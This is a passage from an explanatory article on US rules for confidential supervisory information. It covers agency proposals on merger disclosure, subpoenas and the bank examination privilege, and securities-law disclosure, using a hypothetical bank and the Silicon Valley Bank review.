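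The OCC's cap is also three, but it applies to each transaction or series of transactions. If a national bank's sale fell through and it began another, the count would apparently start again. The OCC asks commenters whether it should define "transaction" more clearly and whether it should adopt the FDIC's five-year limit.

Under the OCC's proposal, the buyer would also have to promise not to mention the findings in any contract with the bank. It could offer a lower price because of the bank's 3 rating, but the merger agreement could not make the deal depend on an upgrade to 2. The OCC wants to prevent such clauses because they would pressure the examiners, whose next rating would decide whether the deal went ahead.

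Neither proposal would help if a buyer were an investment firm seeking a majority of the bank's shares. The FDIC's permission is for merger partners that are themselves insured banks, and the OCC's covers mergers and similar combinations, mostly between depository institutions. The bank would have to ask for approval, as it does now. The FDIC would then decide whether there was "good cause", considering factors such as how the recipient intends to use the information, whether it is available elsewhere, and the risk to the bank's safety. That standard sounds easier to meet than the Federal Reserve's substantial need, although the FDIC official would have "sole discretion" over the decision.

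### How far to loosen the rule

Bowman gave two examples in January 2026 of useful information that the present rules hold back. Banks tell one another about new kinds of fraud, but if some of the data is CSI, the rules can forbid them to pass it on, even where this would protect every bank. Examiners also spend a great deal of time reviewing banks' defences against cyberattack, and banks hesitate to discuss the results because they fear criminal penalties. (The OCC would remove the reference to such penalties from its rule.)

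The examples show a real drawback of confidentiality, though probably a smaller one than they suggest. A bank's record of a new cheque fraud is its own business information, so the bank can already warn other banks about the fraud. The difficulty arises when the useful information came from an examiner, for instance in a letter explaining which control had failed.

Neither the FDIC nor the OCC has proposed letting one bank share its findings with another outside a merger, so the proposals would do little about Bowman's examples. The OCC is considering such an exception, perhaps with notice to the agency within 15 days after the disclosure, but worries that banks would press one another for their findings. Its draft would allow disclosure in an "anonymized anecdote" if nobody could combine the story with public information to work out whom it was about. This small provision might help, because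 a warning about a cyber weakness could often take that form.

Bowman said the Federal Reserve was reviewing ways to define CSI better or to allow more sharing, including by exempting limited uses from the definition. The Federal Reserve had apparently not published a proposal by early December 2026. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) extended the comment period on the agency's proposal by five weeks. Neither the FDIC nor the OCC seems to have issued a final rule since comments closed.

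The banking industry supports the FDIC's changes, at least in part. ICBA (2026), an association of community banks, said it had advocated them. The direct savings would be very small. The FDIC estimates that banks would make about 69 fewer requests a year and save at least $19,807 in total, across 4,345 insured institutions. The case for the changes therefore depends on effects the FDIC could not measure, such as business decisions delayed two weeks while banks wait for an answer, and useful disclosures that banks never ask to make.

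A better argument for the merger provisions is that a buyer that learns of a serious weakness only after completion may not have the money or staff to fix it, so the weakness lasts longer. The OCC also writes that the strong need for findings during due diligence gives people an incentive to get round its restrictions. If buyers are going to find out anyway, it is better that they do so under a signed agreement than through informal hints.

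The main danger is still a run. Two unsuccessful bidders would know that a competitor had a liquidity problem, even after they returned the papers. The FDIC does not expect the risk of leaks to rise materially, because it has long approved these disclosures and because the recipients typically have close connections with the bank and an interest in protecting its information. That description fits the bank's lawyer better than a losing bidder, which may be competing for the same large depositors.

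If banks are allowed to disclose findings, they could also be forced to in practice. Once buyers know that a bank can show its rating, well-rated banks will show theirs, and buyers will take a refusal as a sign of a 3 or worse. The OCC raises a similar concern about service providers, asking whether a powerful one might require a bank to hand over its findings as a condition of doing business. Buyers have at least as much leverage over a bank that needs to be sold.

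Examiners might also write less frankly. An examiner who knows that two bidders will read the report next month has a reason to soften a criticism that could end the sale, and the bank's managers have a reason to ask the examiner to do so. The OCC's ban on mentioning findings in contracts would remove the most direct source of pressure, but the examiner would still know that the bidders would read the report.

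Under the OCC's proposal, a consultant or other service provider that received CSI would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. It would also have to acknowledge that it was an "institution-affiliated party", which banking agencies can fine or bar from the industry. By statute, an outside contractor normally falls into this category only by knowingly or recklessly taking part in serious misconduct, so a consultant who agreed to this would concede in advance much of what the OCC would otherwise have to prove.

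A large consulting firm might accept this requirement for a large fee, but a small one that works for community banks might well refuse. A bank with an MRA would then have fewer consultants to help it fix the problem. The OCC asks commenters whether the requirement would have that effect. It probably would, and the OCC can already punish a consultant who discloses findings by suing for breach of the agreement.

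### What the agencies pass on

Agencies share a great deal of CSI with each other without any action by the bank. Under section 261.22 of the rule in eCFR, the Reserve Bank or senior Board officials may give CSI to the OCC, the FDIC, the CFPB or a state banking agency for any legitimate supervisory or regulatory purpose, whether or not the other agency has asked. The rule does not require anyone to tell the bank about the sharing. The FDIC has an interest in the liquidity MRA because it insures Example Bank's deposits. Senior Board officials may also send findings to the Attorney General or the federal housing department in connection with the laws against discrimination in lending.

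The OCC proposes to let national banks share more findings with other authorities themselves. A bank that wanted to give OCC findings to the Federal Reserve would send the OCC a notice and a copy, and could go ahead if it heard no objection within 15 days of the OCC's acknowledgement. The FDIC would have to demand the information first, for one of a few purposes such as setting insurance premiums or preparing for the bank's failure. Other federal agencies would also have to demand it and sign a confidentiality agreement. The proposal leaves out state agencies, though the OCC asks whether to add them. A national bank could therefore share findings if the OCC didn't object, whereas Example Bank can't disclose anything if its Reserve Bank contact doesn't reply.

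Police forces, prosecutors and most other government bodies must apply in writing to the Federal Reserve's General Counsel. Suppose a federal prosecutor is investigating a loan officer at Example Bank for taking bribes. Her letter must identify the information she wants, state the legal purpose, and explain why she can't get it from the bank or another source. She must also promise not to share it outside her office without permission, and address the federal law that protects customers' financial records. The General Counsel may approve the request if the prosecutor needs the information for a formal investigation or other official duties, has given satisfactory assurances that she will keep it confidential, and is not asking for anything that conflicts with the Board's policies. She faces an easier test than a merger partner because she does not have to show that her need outweighs the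 need for secrecy.

If one of her investigators asks the bank directly for the report of examination, the bank should refer him to the General Counsel. The bank may still give him its own loan files if the privacy laws allow it.

Congress has a stronger claim to CSI than the public does. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so the Board cannot rely on Exemption 8 to refuse a committee's request for a bank's report. The Justice Department reads this provision as covering the two chambers and their committees, but treats a member who writes alone much like any other requester. Agencies have to negotiate the terms on which a committee sees CSI because they have little control over what its members do with it afterward. The Constitution protects members from legal action over what they say in debate, which would include reading out a bank's rating.

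A bank has less freedom when Congress contacts it directly. Congress is not on the Federal Reserve's list of recipients, so if a senator writes to Example Bank about its rating, the bank needs the General Counsel's permission before it can answer. The OCC's proposed rule would not apply to requests from congressional committees or members. This exclusion makes sense for requests to the OCC, but the draft does not make clear whether it also covers a committee's letter to a national bank. A bank that receives such a letter should not assume it is free to reply.

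A separate rule, section 211.27 of the same title of federal regulations, covers sharing with foreign bank supervisors. If Example Bank opened a branch in London, the Board could give its findings to the British supervisor if it decided that doing so was appropriate for supervisory purposes and would not prejudice the interests of the United States. It would first have to obtain, where necessary, the British supervisor's agreement to keep the information confidential as far as British law allows. The FDIC's proposal would let FDIC officials share findings abroad for good cause, within the limits of the statute on which the Board's rule is also based.

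The qualification about foreign law matters because a court or a public-access law in the other country might oblige the supervisor to disclose what it received. Foreign supervisors may also get findings through a bank's owners, since all three agencies' lists of affiliates would include a foreign parent company, and its home supervisor may ask to see the findings it holds. The OCC has in the past restricted disclosure to some foreign affiliates for such reasons. It decided against a restriction this time because it had not seen the risks materialise and thought a foreign parent needs the information to oversee its bank.

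### Privileged papers that the bank hands over

Banks also give information to their supervisors, and some of it is legally privileged. Suppose Example Bank's lawyers write a memo on whether the bank misreported its liquidity, and the examiners ask to read it. A client that voluntarily shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider normally loses the right to keep that advice from everyone else. Under that rule, the shareholder suing the bank could demand the memo by arguing that the examiners had already seen it.

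A federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), prevents this. A person who submits information to a federal banking agency, the CFPB, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege they could assert against others. Example Bank can let the examiners read the memo and still refuse to give it to the shareholder. The statute does not preserve the privilege against the agency that received the memo, so the bank should expect the Federal Reserve to be able to use it. It also does not cover a memo that the bank itself gives to a prosecutor. If a federal banking agency passes the memo to another federal agency, 12 U.S.C. 1821(t) keeps the transfer from waiving the privilege.

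These statutes do not settle whether the agency keeps its own privilege when a bank shows findings to a possible buyer. The OCC argues that it would, because the buyer and the OCC have a common interest in effective supervision. Some courts have accepted a similar argument about companies that share legal advice with business partners. But a bidder is mainly interested in the price, and a judge might doubt that competing bidders have much interest in common with the OCC.

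## Answering a subpoena or a lawsuit

A litigant can ask a judge to order Example Bank to produce its examination findings, whereas a prospective buyer can only ask the bank for them. Suppose the bank reports a large outflow of deposits and its share price drops. Some shareholders sue the bank and its managers in federal court, alleging that the managers described liquidity as strong when they knew it was not. The shareholders demand the report of examination to show what the managers knew.

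### The bank's first steps

A party to a federal lawsuit usually gets documents from its opponent by serving a request under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It needs a subpoena to get them from someone outside the case. Section 261.24 of the Federal Reserve's rule, as eCFR reproduces it, requires anyone who receives a subpoena or court order for CSI to do four things:

1. Promptly tell the Board's General Counsel what the other side has demanded, along with any facts that bear on whether the Board should release it.
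2. Tell whoever issued the demand about the Board's rule, and in particular about the duty to apply to the General Counsel.
3. Tell the court about the rule "at the appropriate time".
4. Decline to produce the information or testify about it, and give the regulation as the reason.

The section refers anyone who receives a Rule 34 request directly to the application procedure in section 261.23. Example Bank would still be wise to take all four steps, because the shareholders will probably ask the judge to compel production next. If the examination was joint, the bank should also tell the state agency.

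If the shareholders subpoena the treasurer, she must attend and "respectfully decline" to discuss the findings. She still has to answer questions about the bank's own business, such as how she made the forecast that predates the examination. The bank must also hand over its own records on time. If it withholds a document as privileged, federal procedure requires it to describe the document in enough detail for the other side to contest the claim. A careless description can reveal a finding, so "Letter from a banking agency, 3 March" is safer than "Letter about liquidity deficiencies, 3 March".

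The shareholders then have to apply to the General Counsel under section 261.23(b). Their application must include:

- the case number, the court, and a copy of the complaint or other pleading that sets out their claims;
- any earlier decisions or pending motions that may bear on whether the information is relevant;
- a narrow and specific description of what they want, by document where possible;
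- its relevance to the issues in the case;
- the reason they cannot get the information, or an adequate equivalent, from any other source;
- a commitment to obtain a protective order acceptable to the Board, meaning a court order that limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it.

The third and fifth items are difficult for people who have never seen the report, because they have to describe it narrowly and explain why the bank's own records would not be enough. The bank can also apply if it thinks the report would help its defence, and the Board may then ask the shareholders to show that they need the report before it decides.

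The General Counsel applies the same substantial-need test as for a merger partner. The Federal Reserve Board explained in 2020 that when it allows CSI to be used in private litigation, it generally requires a protective order and requires that the information be filed under seal. If the General Counsel refuses, the shareholders have exhausted their administrative remedies and can subpoena the Board itself.

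### When a court orders the bank to produce

The shareholders may prefer to skip the Board and ask the judge to compel the bank. Under section 261.24(b), if a court orders disclosure, whoever holds the information "shall continue to decline" to disclose it and must report the order to the Board. The section makes an exception for an order from a federal court in a proceeding where the Board "has had the opportunity to appear and oppose discovery". The rule therefore bars Example Bank from obeying a state judge, an arbitrator, or a federal judge who ruled before the Board had a chance to object.

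If a bank in that position refuses to comply, the judge can hold it in contempt or impose other sanctions, but if it complies, it breaks the Board's rule and may risk prosecution.

*In re Bankers Trust Company* (Brown, 1995), decided by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, involved a New York bank in this position. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, had sued Bankers Trust for fraud over two derivative contracts, claiming about $195 million. It wanted the Federal Reserve's examination reports on the bank's leveraged derivatives business and the papers the bank had prepared for the examiners. It applied to the Federal Reserve Board, which found no substantial need for the documents and refused. Instead of taking the Board to court, Procter & Gamble asked the trial judge to compel the bank to produce them.

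The judge heard the motion by telephone. Procter & Gamble had told the Board about the call, but the Board did not take part. The judge ruled that the Board's regulations could not limit the court's control over discovery (the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties obtain evidence) and that the bank examination privilege "doesn't exist". He ordered the bank to give Procter & Gamble the business records it had submitted to the Board and the papers it had prepared for the examination. The examination reports were to go to the judge for private (*in camera*) review.

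The Sixth Circuit agreed with the trial judge about the regulation. It held that Congress had given the Board only general powers to make rules, which did not include the power to "direct a party to deliberately disobey a court order". The Board's ownership of the reports didn't matter either, because Rule 34 applies to documents in a party's possession, whoever owns them. But the court disagreed with the judge about the privilege. It held that the privilege existed and that he should have let the Board assert it, so it cancelled his order and sent the case back.

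Judge Sessions (1997), in *Merchants Bank v. Vescio*, followed this decision in Vermont. Two borrowers in bankruptcy were suing their bank, and the bankruptcy judge ordered it to produce its examination reports. The Federal Reserve ordered the bank not to comply, and the FDIC said the bank could not disclose FDIC documents either. The bankruptcy judge responded by instructing the borrowers to seek a contempt order against the FDIC. On appeal, Sessions called the bank's situation a "false dilemma", since the regulations could not be enforced against a discovery order. But he reversed the order because the agencies had not had a proper chance to claim their privilege. The Federal Reserve clearly knew about the case, but Sessions held that this was not enough and that the borrowers had to join the Federal Reserve in the motion.

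Other courts have sided with the agencies. Sessions cites a 1991 Maine decision, which held that a bank does not have "custody, possession or control" of its examination reports under Rule 34. He also cites a 1994 Kansas decision, which held that a court should not compel production until the party seeking the documents has completed the agencies' procedures. Both came from trial courts and predate *Bankers Trust*. According to the case database Syfert, the Sixth Circuit restated its holding in *Beck v. Haik* in 2004 for agencies that rely on the general federal "housekeeping" statute, and cited a 1994 Ninth Circuit decision in support.

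In *Bankers Trust* the Federal Reserve told the Sixth Circuit that its application procedure was the only lawful way to get CSI. An applicant whom the Board refuses can still go to court, but must sue the Board, which knows why the information is sensitive. In a 1997 letter the OCC told a judge that it had directed a bank's lawyers not to give him 12 years of examination reports, even to review in private, because producing them would violate federal law. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Crowe Horwath LLP*, a dispute with an accounting firm, the FDIC argued that a judge should review its privilege claim only to see whether it was "arbitrary and capricious", the lenient test that courts apply to many agency decisions.

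The Federal Reserve has a fair point about who should defend the secret. A bank that is losing a lawsuit may have little interest in protecting the examiners' candour, and if the report helps its case it will want the judge to see it. But this is a reason to give the agency notice and a hearing. It does not justify telling a private company to disobey a judge who has already heard the agency and rejected its arguments, and the exception in the Board's present rule accepts as much for federal courts. (Brown's account of the 1995 version mentions no such exception.)

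The FDIC's argument about the standard of review would matter more in practice. Under the lenient test, the agency weighs the need for the report, and the judge decides only whether it did so reasonably. When a court applies the privilege, the judge weighs the need instead. It seems wrong for an agency to largely decide whether the public sees evidence of how well it did its job.

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* has probably weakened the agencies' position further by ending *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. According to Casemine's *Bankers Trust Co. v. Procter & Gamble*, a summary of the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the court refused to defer to the Board even while that practice was in force. Congress could still explicitly authorize the Board to override discovery orders, since the Sixth Circuit objected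 only that the existing statutes were too general.

Example Bank should therefore try to qualify for the exception. It should tell the Board about the shareholders' motion the day it arrives, and ask the judge to join the Board as a party, or at least formally invite it to join, before ruling. If the judge has already ruled, the bank should ask for a delay so that the Board can be heard, and appeal if the judge refuses. These steps work less well in state court, where the Federal Rules do not apply and the exception is not available. There, the bank would need the Board's permission or a very quick appeal.

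### What the bank examination privilege covers

If the regulation cannot keep the report from the shareholders, the outcome depends on the bank examination privilege. According to *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege* (Epstein, Scheffel and Vlietstra, 2016), trial or appeal courts in every federal circuit have recognised it. Much of the modern doctrine comes from a shareholder suit rather like the one against Example Bank. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992).

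Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a New England bank holding company, alleged that between September 1989 and April 1990 its officers had been unduly optimistic about bad loans and the reserves to cover them. They asked the company for its examination reports, but a court in Rhode Island declined to order their release. They then asked the OCC and the Federal Reserve, which refused, so they subpoenaed both agencies. A trial judge in Washington ordered the agencies to produce everything they had sent to the company and the factual parts of the examiners' notes of interviews with its staff. He complained that "[e]verybody has it at the bank, except the shareholders," and suggested that the agencies should not send the documents to banks if they wanted secrecy.

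The D.C. Circuit held that the trial judge was wrong to give any weight to the company's already having the reports. Examiners must tell a bank its faults before it can correct them, so a privilege that ended when the bank received its report would protect almost nothing. The court upheld the order for the factual parts of the interview notes. It sent the question of the reports back to the judge because he had not made clear what he considered in deciding that the shareholders' need outweighed the privilege.

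Ginsburg based the privilege on the informal way banks are supervised. Examiners comment, the bank responds, and they usually settle their differences without a formal order. In 1991, for example, the OCC issued 83 cease-and-desist orders while supervising about 3,800 national banks. The court thought examiners and banks would be less frank if outsiders could obtain their communications.

Sessions held that a bank cannot assert the privilege on the agency's behalf, because the privilege belongs to the agency. The bank may then have no defence if the agency does not intervene. In a North Carolina class action, military customers accused a national bank of overcharging them, and the bank withheld material about its OCC examinations. The parties told the OCC about the request, but the OCC declined to intervene. The court overruled the bank's objections, as WBK's *Litigation Developments* reports,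 and had earlier overruled another bank's.

The bank-examination privilege protects an examiner's opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (I)* (2022) describes it as a variation of the deliberative-process privilege, which protects the opinions officials form before an agency reaches a final decision. An examiner may hesitate to call a forecast naive if shareholders will read it, but she has less reason to hesitate over recording how much cash the bank held on a given day.

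The distinction is harder to apply to what bank staff tell examiners. Suppose the treasurer had volunteered in an interview that she doubted her own cash forecast. An examiner's note of that remark could count as factual, like the notes in the Fleet/Norstar case, and go to the shareholders. The Sixth Circuit's version of the privilege also covers a bank's responses to the agency's opinions, so the same remark might be protected if she had made it in reply to a criticism. Information that examiners didn't know to ask for would then get the least protection, although secrecy is supposed to encourage staff to volunteer it. Agencies also do not always claim the privilege for what banks give them. In *Lundy v. Interfirst Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1985), the OCC did not claim it for documents that a bank had submitted during its regular examination.

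Even an opinion loses its protection if there is good cause to disclose it. Ginsburg adopted five factors from a 1979 decision about the failure of Franklin National Bank, and told courts to consider at least these:

1. how relevant the evidence is;
2. whether other evidence is available;
3. how serious the lawsuit and its issues are;
4. what role the government plays in the lawsuit;
5. whether disclosure would make government employees more timid in future.

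The judge has to weigh them case by case, often after reading the documents *in camera*, and can require redactions or issue a protective order to limit the harm. A year later, in another case about examination documents, the D.C. Circuit (1993) added that courts should construe privileges strictly. It also told the trial court not to rely exclusively on the Board's definition of CSI in deciding whether the documents were privileged.

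An agency can argue against disclosure in court and still lose. In *Wultz et al v. Bank of China Limited* (Scheindlin, 2013), a family was suing Bank of China under the Antiterrorism Act over a relative's death, and the judge ordered the bank to produce investigative files and correspondence with its US regulators. She denied the same motion against the OCC but left the family free to renew it. The OCC asked her to reconsider the order, arguing among other things that people would see it as eroding the privilege. Orrick's *Federal District Court Denies OCC's Motion Seeking Reconsideration of Order Compelling Production* (2013) reports that she refused a few weeks later.

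### Three passages from Example Bank's report

Suppose the liquidity and management sections of Example Bank's report contain these three passages:

1. "On 31 March, $9 billion of the bank's $16 billion in deposits was uninsured, and ten customers held a quarter of that amount."
2. "It is unrealistic to assume that only 10 per cent of uninsured deposits would leave in a crisis."
3. "The head of information technology lacks the experience that a bank of this size needs."

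The shareholders' lawyers could file two motions, as the plaintiff did in *Golden v. BofI Holding, Inc. et al*, a California case over documents that the OCC considered privileged. They would request any factual material in one motion and ask the judge to override the privilege for the rest in the other.

The first passage is factual, so the privilege does not cover it and the judge does not have to weigh the five factors. He might still black out anything that identifies a customer. The passage is also CSI under the Board's regulation, so the bank cannot hand it over just because the shareholders ask. The shareholders may not need it, because the bank's own ledgers contain the same figures and are not CSI.

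The second passage is an opinion, so a judge would have to weigh the factors. It is highly relevant if the examiners gave it to the managers before the managers told investors that liquidity was strong. If they gave it later, it is weaker evidence of what the managers knew at the time, though the D.C. Circuit warned in 1993 against treating the date alone as decisive. The bank's records would show that the forecast assumed 10 per cent, but probably not that examiners had told the managers this was unrealistic. The board minutes might record what the examiners said, but that part of the minutes is also CSI.

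A fraud claim on behalf of many investors is serious, which also favours disclosure. The government's role favours secrecy, because the Federal Reserve isn't a party and nobody accuses it of wrongdoing. Disclosure could make examiners more timid in future, but a protective order would reduce that risk, and the outflow of deposits has already made much of the problem public. If the examiners told the managers about the problem before the managers made their statements, a judge would probably order the bank to produce the passage under seal. If the examiners told them months afterwards, the judge could rule either way.

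The third passage should stay secret. It is an opinion with almost no bearing on whether the managers misled anyone about liquidity. It is also a personal criticism, and examiners would soon stop putting such criticisms in writing if they turned up in lawsuits. The judge can have the passage blacked out before the shareholders see the page.

### State claims and recent disputes

The shareholders might do better with claims under state law. In federal court, state law generally governs privilege for such claims, and a state may not recognise a privilege for bank examinations. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, an article on the website of the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses this mismatch. An investor that had lost $5 million sued Porter Bancorp, a Kentucky bank holding company, for breach of contract and under Kentucky's securities law, saying the company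 had misrepresented its bank's condition. The court held that the federal privilege did not apply and ordered the company to produce examination documents, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2015). A plaintiff's choice between federal and state claims can thus decide whether an examiner's opinion stays private, although the examiner's need for candour is the same either way.

American courts still seem to read the privilege narrowly. LexisNexis' *Bank Examination Privilege Compliance Checklist* (2025) describes a recent federal ruling against banks that had used the privilege to withhold CSI and examination reports. It presents the ruling as a sign that courts are scrutinizing the privilege more closely and are more willing to allow disclosure.

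A harder version of the conflict reached New York in 2026. On 13 October FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, barred UBS from giving a New York judge 33 documents from FINMA's supervision of Credit Suisse, which UBS had taken over in 2023. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Supervisory privilege* that the ban covers even private (*in camera*) review by the judge, on the ground that only Swiss courts could review the privilege. Example Bank can usually resolve its conflict in federal court by making sure that the Board gets a hearing, but UBS cannot do the same, because an order from the New York judge would not release it from FINMA's ban.

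## Telling investors the truth without revealing the findings

Example Bank's shareholders are suing over its claim that its liquidity was strong. Suppose that claim appeared in the bank's annual report. When the managers wrote it, securities law forbade them to mislead investors, but the Federal Reserve's rule forbade them to mention the rating of 3 or the four MRAs.

### When a company has to speak

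Most investor fraud claims rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Part (b) forbids untrue statements of material fact. It also forbids a company to leave out a material fact if doing so makes "the statements made" misleading.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Example Bank's downgrade from 2 to 3 would probably be material, since it can raise the bank's costs and delay a merger. The liquidity MRA very likely would be too. But a company does not have to publish a fact just because it is material.

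The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a sulphur limit of 0.5 per cent for shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41 per cent.

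Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b). It argued that Item 303 of the SEC's disclosure rules, which requires companies to report known trends and uncertainties likely to affect their results, required Macquarie to discuss the limit. The Court held unanimously that a breach of Item 303 supports such a claim only if the omission makes something the company said misleading. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information, but not "pure omissions", where a company says nothing about a subject. According to Law360's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Moab Partners, L.P., et al*, the Court left it to lower courts to work out what counts as a half-truth.

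The ruling limits private lawsuits, but companies must still comply with Item 303, and the SEC can still enforce it. The item requires a company to identify known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to change its liquidity materially. A company that identifies a material deficiency must also say what it is doing about it. Example Bank has listed its own shares rather than a holding company's, so it files its annual report with the Federal Reserve, under essentially the same content rules. The Federal Reserve therefore both checks whether the bank has told investors enough and forbids it to tell them the findings.

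Companies that register new shares with the SEC face a stricter rule. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes them liable for omitting a material fact that the law required them to state, even if they did not mean to deceive. Banks' securities are exempt from that registration, but bank holding companies' securities are not.

### Three drafts of a liquidity disclosure

The usual solution is to disclose the weakness and leave out the regulator's opinion of it. Item 303 requires the bank to discuss its liquidity, not the examiners' views, and the bank's own ledgers contain most of the relevant facts. Suppose Example Bank has $2 billion in cash and borrowing that it can draw the same day. Its treasurer might consider three drafts of the disclosure.

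The first draft is unlawful under the CSI rule:

> The Federal Reserve has lowered our composite rating to 3 and directed us to correct our liquidity forecast.

The statement is true, and investors would like to know it, but neither is a defence for disclosing it. A vaguer version, such as "we are improving our forecasts in response to regulatory feedback", would also reveal that examiners had criticised the forecasts.

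The second draft would mislead investors:

> Our liquidity is strong, and our stress tests show that we could meet withdrawals in a severe crisis. If many depositors left at once, our results could suffer.

The stress tests assumed that only 10 per cent of uninsured deposits would leave, which the treasurer no longer believes. A reader would assume that the managers trust a test they cite. The closing warning does not help much, and it would also be misleading if large depositors had already begun to leave.

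Adding "we believe" would not make the draft safe. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case under section 11, the Supreme Court said that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut its basis. One of its examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful while knowing that the federal government takes the opposite view. A bank that calls its liquidity management sound after receiving a liquidity MRA is in much the same position, and because it cannot disclose the MRA, it has to delete the claim.

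The third draft satisfies both sets of rules:

> On 31 March, $9 billion of our $16 billion in deposits was uninsured, and ten customers held $2.25 billion of that. We had $2 billion in cash and same-day borrowing, enough to cover withdrawals of about 22 per cent of uninsured deposits. Beyond that, we would have to sell securities, possibly at a loss. We are arranging further borrowing but do not yet know how much we will obtain.

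This shows investors that the bank would be $250 million short if its ten largest uninsured depositors left on the same day. Every figure comes from the bank's own records. The draft leaves out the treasurer's new assumption that 25 per cent would leave, because that number may come from the MRA. It also describes the steps the bank is taking to fix the problem without saying who asked for those steps.

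Other consequences of the rating are harder to handle this way. If last year's report said that Example Bank planned to buy another bank soon, the fall to 3 may have made the plan unrealistic. The managers can say that they no longer expect to make an acquisition this year, but they cannot explain why, and investors may guess the reason. The bank can reduce the guesswork by publishing the same liquidity figures every quarter, so that investors do not take their publication as a sign that something has happened.

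An insider who knows a material secret about a company must either disclose it or refrain from trading the company's shares. The managers of Example Bank may not disclose the rating, so they should not trade while it remains material and secret. The bank should suspend any purchases of its own shares for the same reason.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), like Example Bank, was a state-chartered member of the Federal Reserve System, but it was about ten times as large. Its customers were mainly technology and life-science companies and the venture capital funds that backed them. The group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of this money into long-term mortgage securities, whose market value falls when interest rates rise. Accounting rules let a bank carry such securities at cost if it intends and is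 able to hold them to maturity. The bank then reports the losses in its disclosures but does not subtract them from the value of the securities on its balance sheet.

On 28 April 2023, seven weeks after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve Board published a review of its own supervision. The table draws on two chapters of that review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* and *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. A matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) is a more urgent kind of MRA.

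| Date | What examiners told SVB or its parent | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2021 | Management rated 2 | Very fast growth |
| 2 November 2021 | Two MRIAs and four MRAs on liquidity | Share price peaks on 15 November |
| 31 May 2022 | Three MRIAs, on the board, risk management and internal audit | Short sellers have been increasing their bets since April |
| 17 August 2022 | Composite and management ratings cut to 3, liquidity from 1 to 2 | Credit ratings unchanged |
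| 15 November 2022 | MRA on interest-rate models | Growing unrealised losses on securities |
| 8 March 2023 | A further downgrade and an informal agreement still in preparation | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss and a share sale |

The letter of November 2021 criticised much the same thing as Example Bank's MRA. Examiners wrote that SVB's stress test compared its deposits with those of banks that were not really comparable, and that its assumptions about emergency funding were unrealistic. SVB built a new test and began to fail it in July 2022. By the end of August, the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October managers changed some of the assumptions, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash.

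The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* counts 31 open safety-and-soundness findings when SVB failed, about three times as many as at similar firms. The reviewers wrote that supervisors had been slow to act on what they found. Examiners noticed weaknesses in SVB's interest-rate risk management in three successive examinations before issuing a formal finding. They also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement requiring SVB and its parent to fix several problems, including with liquidity, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

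Outsiders knew none of this, but SVB's regulatory reports showed that about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with 41 per cent at similar large banks. Its filings also showed the unrealised losses. Even so, on 1 March 2023, 12 analysts rated the shares a "buy", 11 a "hold" and only one a "sell".

On 8 March SVB's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares. Uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March, which would have brought the total to roughly 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed SVB that morning.

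### The secret record comes out

Along with its review, the Federal Reserve published 25 documents, most of which would normally have stayed secret. They included six years of examination reports and letters, the August 2022 ratings letter and a draft of the undelivered agreement. The Board said the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for confidentiality, given the bank's failure and the extraordinary response it had required. The eCFR text of section 261.20(c) preserves the Board's authority to make such disclosures at its discretion. Only the Board could have released the documents in this way, and it did so after the bank had failed, when disclosure could no longer cause a run on it.

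SVB's ratings came up in open court in July 2026, when its former chief executive testified in a trial over the FDIC's claims that the bank's leaders had mismanaged its assets. He acknowledged receiving multimillion-dollar payouts and selling nearly $30 million of stock while regulators downgraded the bank's risk management, according to Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*. His testimony does not establish that he traded because of the ratings, but such sales can look suspicious once the ratings are public.

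Investors have also sued SVB's former executives, directors, underwriters and auditor. On 13 June 2025 Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the claims, as Bloomberg Law's *KPMG, Underwriters, Leaders Stay in Silicon Valley Bank Suit* (2025) reports. According to KTMC, a law firm for the investors, she held that the statements about SVB's risk management and internal controls were specific enough to sue over. The defendants had argued that the statements were opinion or "puffery", vague praise that no reasonable investor relies on.

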